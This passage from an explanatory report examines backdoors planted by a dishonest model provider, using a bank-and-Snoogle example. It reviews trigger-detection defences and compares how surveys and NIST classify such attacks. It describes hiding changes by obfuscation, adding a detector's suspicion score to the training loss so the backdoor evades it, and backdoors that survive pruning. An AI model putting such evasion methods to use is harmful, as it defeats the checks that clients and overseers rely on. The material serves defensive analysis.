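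This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs, n. But small errors grow when the client extends the line. To guarantee a score within δ of the right one, the method needs a model whose scores are within δ/(20n) of the right ones on most ordinary inputs. With 100 inputs, the delivered model has to be 2,000 times as precise as the corrected score.

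Another of their methods produces a whole clean model, for yes-or-no tasks that resemble a shallow decision tree. Any sufficiently accurate model of such a task must reflect the same few important combinations of inputs, with or without a backdoor. The client queries the delivered model to find these combinations, then estimates how much each one matters from its own labelled data. The result is practically the same whichever accurate model the provider delivered. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn some of these tasks from random examples alone, so this method may also take much less computation than training a new model from scratch.

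The client has to know that the task has the right form (nearly linear, nearly polynomial or tree-like) and that its inputs are spread evenly over a known region. The provider must have no influence over either. The client can check the delivered model's accuracy with a modest number of examples, but it generally has to assume that the task has the right form.

Lending is unlikely to meet these conditions. For decision trees of depth log n, where n is the number of yes-or-no inputs, the allowed error rate is on the order of 1/n², or roughly one in 10,000 with 100 inputs. Even an honest version of the bank's classifier gets 8% of loans wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary, and although they justify more research, the bank can't use them yet.

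### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A client could also leave the backdoor in place and try to recognise triggers as they come in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest model, f.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a model f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
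4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

In the bank example, this would be like a customer paying Snoogle to get one unaltered application approved, when Snoogle had no say in who the customer was.

To check a suspicious input, the defender can use the delivered model to label a sample of ordinary inputs, train a fresh model on that sample, and compare the two models' answers on the suspicious input. Suppose the backdoor affects one application in 10,000 and the sample contains 2,000. As in the bank's acceptance test, there is about an 82% chance that none of them is affected, in which case the fresh model can't have learned the backdoor from them. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most of the fresh models disagree with the delivered one.

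With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models of a given kind can label in every possible combination, and it is three for the three-weight loan program. Christiano and colleagues also prove a result for defenders with limited computing power: if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, an efficient defender can flag triggers in that class, provided ε is small enough.

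Detecting inputs that trigger a backdoor can be easier than learning the model. Suppose a decision tree asks yes-or-no questions and every combination of answers is equally likely. Only one in 16,384 inputs then reaches any given endpoint 14 questions down. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to sit that deep, so the defender can flag any input that goes unusually far down the tree. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

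Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a change to a program by scrambling the program, so that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. A large neural network can represent such a program, so no defence is guaranteed to work for neural networks in general.

The positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random, but Snoogle picks its own. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the opposite assumption, with the attacker choosing the input and nature choosing the task. The defence can also take a lot of computation. For 95% confidence, the strategy in the proof for efficient defenders trains 600 fresh models, and a client able to do that might not need a provider.

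### What the bank can do

If the bank holds the training data, it can train a simple model of its own to check Snoogle's classifier. If the simple model gets 88% of ordinary applications right and Snoogle's gets 92%, the two will disagree on between 4% and 20% of them. Staff could review every application that Snoogle's classifier approves and the simple model refuses. These would probably include any bad applicant who used the trigger, even if nobody could detect the backdoor. But if a corrupt clerk has poisoned the records, both models may make the same mistake, so the bank should filter the data first.

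If the bank has only the delivered model and a few hundred loans it trusts, it can prune the network, retrain it and repeat the acceptance test. This may well remove a backdoor that Snoogle made by ordinary poisoning, but it isn't a reliable defence against a provider that planned for pruning.

If the bank can only send queries, it can't be sure that today's answers come from the model it tested last month. It can still have Snoogle's classifier label a large number of ordinary applications, train a smaller model on the answers and use that one instead. The smaller model can't learn a signature check, because ordinary applications don't contain valid signatures. However, it will probably be less accurate, and the bank has to pay for the training.

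An easier precaution is to leave less room for a trigger. The bank can round incomes and amounts to the nearest hundred, write every address in one standard format and omit names. Rounding removes an ending like 37.19, and the shortened form has no room for a signature of several hundred bits. Snoogle could still favour everyone of a certain age in a certain postcode.

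## How papers, surveys and standards state the assumptions

Before the bank relies on a published attack or defence, it needs to know whether the researchers allowed for a dishonest Snoogle. This should be in the threat model, but it can be hard to find. The surveys and standards that define the field's terms classify attacks differently and use the same words for different assumptions.

### Where each classification puts a malicious provider

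Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by how the victim gets a model. In training from scratch, the victim collects data from outside sources and trains a model on it from random weights. In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a trained model and adapts it with the collected data. The victim runs the training in both cases. In the third setting, which they call "model training", the victim sends a dataset to an outside firm that runs the whole procedure. The name is unhelpful because all three settings involve training a model, but the category clearly covers a malicious provider.

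*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) starts from the dataset instead. It divides attacks mainly into those that need access only to the training data and those, such as backdoors, that also need some access to inputs when the model is in use. It describes "model poisoning" as a strategy specific to federated learning, so the term doesn't cover Snoogle.

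*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, the review by Gao and colleagues, lists six places where an attacker can insert a backdoor: shared code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning, and the model after deployment. The table compares these schemes with three others.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Where a malicious provider goes |
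|---|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | How the victim gets a model | "Model training" |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Whether the attacker needs access to inputs at the time of use | No main category of its own |
| Li and colleagues | What the victim takes from outside: a dataset, a platform or a model | Third-party platforms |
| Gao and colleagues | The stage affected and the attacker's access | Outsourcing |
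| Fendley and colleagues | Whether the attacker changes the training procedure | Model poisoning |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | The attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Source-code control or model control |

Fendley and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the victim trains the model, and model poisoning as one in which the attacker changes the training procedure and delivers a finished model. Neither definition quite fits if Snoogle adds fake loans to the bank's records, trains the model in the ordinary way and returns it, because Snoogle has changed only the data but the bank didn't do the training.

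In all three scenarios in the scheme by Li and colleagues, the attacker has no control over the inference pipeline, the software that passes inputs to the model and returns its answers. The scheme therefore leaves out the malicious compiler that Clifford and colleagues built. It also leaves out a provider that hosts the finished model, because that provider runs the inference pipeline on its own machines.

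NIST's taxonomy is the closest to an official standard, although its guidance is voluntary. In it, Vassilev and colleagues discuss outsourcing under source-code control, which an attacker can use to plant a backdoor, "particularly when training is outsourced to a more powerful entity". But a provider that edits the weights has model control, and one that adds fake records has control of training data. The taxonomy also gives model poisoning three identification numbers, for attacks on availability, integrity and the supply chain. A NIST planning note from June 2025 reports an error on the page that lists these numbers, so anyone citing them should check for corrections.

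A newer scheme, by Wang and Luan, has no obvious place for a provider that edits weights. They classify attacks by direction: data to data, data to model, model to data, and model to model. They put poisoning under data to model, and their only model-to-model attack is copying a model by querying it.

### How the surveys classify the same two papers

BadNets is a useful test of these schemes because Gu and colleagues stated their threat model clearly. In that model, the provider controls the training, but their experiments mostly used poisoned data.

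Cinà and colleagues put BadNets in the outsourced setting, and Goldblum and colleagues also say that the attacker trains the model. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset for victims to train on, but add that the attack could happen in all three of their scenarios. Fendley and colleagues cite BadNets as an example of work in which poisoning "strictly refers to modifying training data and providing it to a victim". Each description is a defensible account of either the threat model or the experiments, but a reader who saw only one description would learn about only one of the two.

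The paper by Chen and colleagues, who used sunglasses as a trigger, should be easier to classify because their attacker only adds a few examples to the dataset. Goldblum and colleagues say the attack works "without access to model training", and Cinà and colleagues list it under training from scratch and fine-tuning. But Gao and colleagues discuss it with BadNets under outsourcing, as an attack by a third party with "access to the training data and the model".

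The review lists the attack under outsourcing, which looks like a mistake. A bank that trains its own face-recognition model might read this and wrongly conclude that it is safe from the attack.

### Words with several meanings

Some papers use "data poisoning" to describe what the attacker can access. Vassilev and colleagues do this, as do Fendley and colleagues, and both reserve "model poisoning" for attackers with more access. Cinà and colleagues use "data poisoning" more broadly, saying it can occur when attackers corrupt the training data or "gain some control over the learning process", for example when a client outsources training. Gao and colleagues use the term to describe the attacker's goal, saying that a conventional data-poisoning attack lowers a model's overall accuracy, while a backdoor attack avoids doing so.

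The term "poisoning-based" can also mislead. Li and colleagues' chapter on poisoning-based backdoors includes the malicious loss computation by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov and the batch-order attack by Shumailov and colleagues. Neither attack changes any example in the stored dataset, so a client who took "poisoning-based" to mean "visible in the data" would inspect the dataset and miss both.

Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" in different senses, as the Trojan attack shows. The attacker downloads a published model, chooses some of its internal neurons and designs a trigger that strongly activates them. The original training images aren't available, so the attacker works backwards from the model to make substitutes, then retrains part of the model on them with and without the trigger. Li and colleagues count this as a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't have the training set,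 even though the attacker can read every weight. By NIST's definitions it is gray-box, a class that includes attackers who know "the model and its parameters but not the training data". As Goldwasser and colleagues use the term, anyone who inspects the resulting model's weights is a white-box detector, whatever the attacker knew.

Sources also use two labels for an attack that relies on a stand-in model trained on similar data. Cinà and colleagues call it a black-box transfer attack, though they acknowledge that it assumes partial knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues list access to similar data as a common gray-box assumption.

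The word "outsourced" does not specify what the client has handed over. Cinà and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both assume that the client supplies the training data and says what kind of model it wants. Gao and colleagues also say that clients outsource because they lack computing power or machine-learning skills, and a client without those skills may not be able to specify an architecture. Goldblum and colleagues instead write that practitioners "automate and outsource the curation of training data". In that sense, a bank that buys loan records and trains on its own computers has also outsourced. In their shorter article, Cinà and colleagues treat federated learning as a special case of outsourcing in which many participants act as the outside trainer.

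A paper may also mention outside trainers but exclude attacks by them. Mithridates covers training by an outside firm but assumes that the firm is honest. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack that adds a small module to a trained network, and remark that it "falls outside the standard threat model" because it changes the architecture. Such an attack is a real possibility for a client that sent only a task and has no specification to check the network against.

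### What a result covers

Li and colleagues give a rule for applying results from one of their scenarios to another. An attack designed for a poisoned dataset is also possible for a malicious platform or a supplier of finished models, because those attackers can do everything the data supplier can. Defences transfer in the opposite direction, since a client that can repair a downloaded model can also repair one it trained itself.

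An attack that requires control of the training loss doesn't show what someone who only supplies data could do, and cleaning a dataset doesn't protect a client whose provider trains on something else. Li and colleagues make the first point about an attack that gives each image its own trigger, saying that its need to control the training loss greatly reduces the real-world threat. That is a fair judgement for a bank that trains its own models, but it shouldn't reassure a bank whose provider, Snoogle, already controls the loss.

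A client can use the rule to work out which defences it can run, but not whether they will work. For example, a client can prune any network whose weights it has, but the hand-edited backdoors of Hong and colleagues largely survived pruning. A defence tested only on poisoned data has not been tested against a malicious trainer, even if the client can run it.

There is a specific reason to expect worse results against a trainer. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls training can add evasion of known defences to the loss. Suppose a detector gives each network a suspicion score. Snoogle could minimise

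ℓ = ℓ_main + ℓ_backdoor + λ × (suspicion score)

where λ sets how much it cares about being caught. If the optimiser can calculate how the score changes with the weights, it will look for a network that is accurate, backdoored and unsuspicious all at once. Someone who only supplies data can try to anticipate the detector, but can't put its score into the victim's loss.

Attacks are also hard to compare across these settings because the poison fraction, the share of the training data that is poisoned, means little when the attacker runs the training. Fendley and colleagues suggest counting poisoned training updates instead, though they warn that this count may not be directly comparable with a share of the data. The count would also be zero for a provider that trained honestly and then edited the weights.

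### The case for assuming a strong attacker

Researchers often assume that attackers know more than real ones would. Vassilev and colleagues say that the main purpose of white-box attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate defences. Cinà and colleagues concede that such attackers are "not always representative of practical cases" but also find them useful for testing defences. If a defence holds even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, its users don't have to keep it secret.

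Assuming a strong attacker makes a successful defence more convincing, but a successful attack less so. Goldblum and colleagues note that research on attacks which only alter training data has generally assumed that the attacker knows the whole dataset. They also cite a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which found many poisoning methods less effective than claimed when the victim's architecture, optimiser or image processing differed from the original experiment.

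Some attacks work with less knowledge. MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, two methods that Goldblum and colleagues review, make small changes to training images so that the trained model misclassifies a chosen picture. Both worked against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained models on customers' data. Google was the honest trainer, and the attackers supplied only the images.

"Worst-case" usually means that the attacker has full knowledge, not full control. Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every weight at every step but can change only the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied a blind attacker who sees none of this but can change the loss, so neither attacker is simply stronger than the other. A guarantee against a worst-case white-box attacker may therefore still depend on the trainer being honest.

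The real incidents cited in the introductions to the surveys by Cinà and colleagues and by Goldblum and colleagues all involve data from outsiders. Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to make offensive statements, extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search, and spammers manipulated commercial spam filters. None involves a company sabotaging a client's training. This is some reason to worry more about data suppliers, but a weak one, because a client would find it much harder to notice a well-made backdoor than a chatbot making offensive statements.

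The classifications don't establish how likely each attack is. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) complain in *FRAME* that NIST's guidelines leave system owners to decide which risks matter most. In their method, the owner first chooses a specific attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The owner then fills in a questionnaire about how easily that attacker could take various actions and how much harm would result, with answers scored from zero to one. A bank could apply the method once for a fraudster and again for Snoogle, and would probably get two quite different lists of priorities.

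### Features, algorithm, instances and leverage

Octavian Suciu and colleagues proposed a more precise description of attackers in 2018, known by the initials FAIL. It breaks up the large gray area between white-box and black-box into four parts:

- Features: which of the model's inputs the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker knows.
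- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

The fraudster who plants misleading loans knows the fields on the application form, but perhaps not the credit score that the bank looks up separately. The fraudster knows little about the algorithm and has seen no records except their own. They have leverage over the amount they request but not over the credit score. The corrupt clerk knows most of the features and instances and can alter nearly all of them, but may know no more than the fraudster about the algorithm. Calling both of them "gray-box" would hide most of these differences.

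FAIL rates an attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm but not the ability to change it. Snoogle and an all-knowing clerk with permission to edit every field would therefore both get the top mark on all four parts, though only Snoogle can change the algorithm. FAIL suits attackers who work through an honest trainer.

*WAPP* (2026) uses FAIL for that kind of attacker. It presents a system that learns from live traffic what normal requests to a website look like, then writes firewall rules that block everything else. An attacker can send hostile requests during the learning period so that the rules allow them. On one username field, 0.2% poisoned traffic was enough to degrade the rules by the paper's own measure, and 0.5% broke them.

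*WAPP* gives its attacker no, partial or full knowledge of each FAIL component. This treats leverage as something the attacker knows, although FAIL was designed to separate knowledge from control and leverage originally described what the attacker could change.

### A checklist applied to four papers

A reader can avoid most of these problems by ignoring the labels and asking four questions about any paper on poisoning:

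1. Who controls the dataset D, the algorithm A, the random numbers r and the weights θ?
2. What does the attacker know?
3. What does the client check before using the model?
4. Who runs the defence, and do they have the access it needs?

The table lists the answers to these questions for *WAPP*, the blind attack on the loss, the random Fourier backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues, and *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024). The last paper considers both a malicious platform and a malicious supplier of finished models. The table covers only its platform case, in which the client sends the platform a clean dataset, an architecture and a training schedule.

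| Question | *WAPP* | Blind attack on the loss | *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* | Random Fourier backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls D? | Website's operator collects it; attacker sends some of it | Client | Client supplies it; provider can alter it | Provider leaves it unchanged |
| Who controls A? | Operator | Client, except for the attacker's loss code | Provider can alter the schedule but not the architecture | Provider follows the agreed procedure |
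| Who controls r? | Nobody; the rule-writing step is deterministic | Client | Provider, by implication | Provider, which rigs it |
| Who produces θ? | Operator (θ is the set of rules) | Client | Provider | Provider |
| What does the attacker know? | Varies from nothing to everything | Roughly the task, the kind of data and the likely architectures | Everything the client sent | Everything, including a secret key |
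| What can the client check? | How the rules treat normal and hostile requests | Accuracy, and the loss code if it looks | Accuracy and the architecture | Weights, data and r, with any efficient test |
| Who can run a defence? | Operator, before and after learning | Client, during training | Client, on the delivered model | Client, by supplying r itself |

A paper's assumptions about who controls the dataset and the learning algorithm limit what its results can show. *WAPP* filters out untrustworthy traffic before it learns the rules, and in one test this raised its score for resisting poisoning from 53% to 90%. That is encouraging for an operator who runs the learning itself. But if an outside company did the learning, it could write a rule that let its own requests through, and the filter wouldn't prevent this because the company wouldn't need to poison the traffic.

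In the blind attack, the attacker supplies code that changes the loss, and the client trains the model. Fendley and colleagues define model poisoning to include changes to the loss, but they assume that the attacker also trains and delivers the model. Someone who read only the label "model poisoning" might look for a dishonest provider when the problem was in a software library.

The question about r, the random numbers, is the easiest to forget. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* says the malicious platform can manipulate the dataset and the training schedule. A client that took this list as complete might check both and miss a backdoor hidden in the random numbers.
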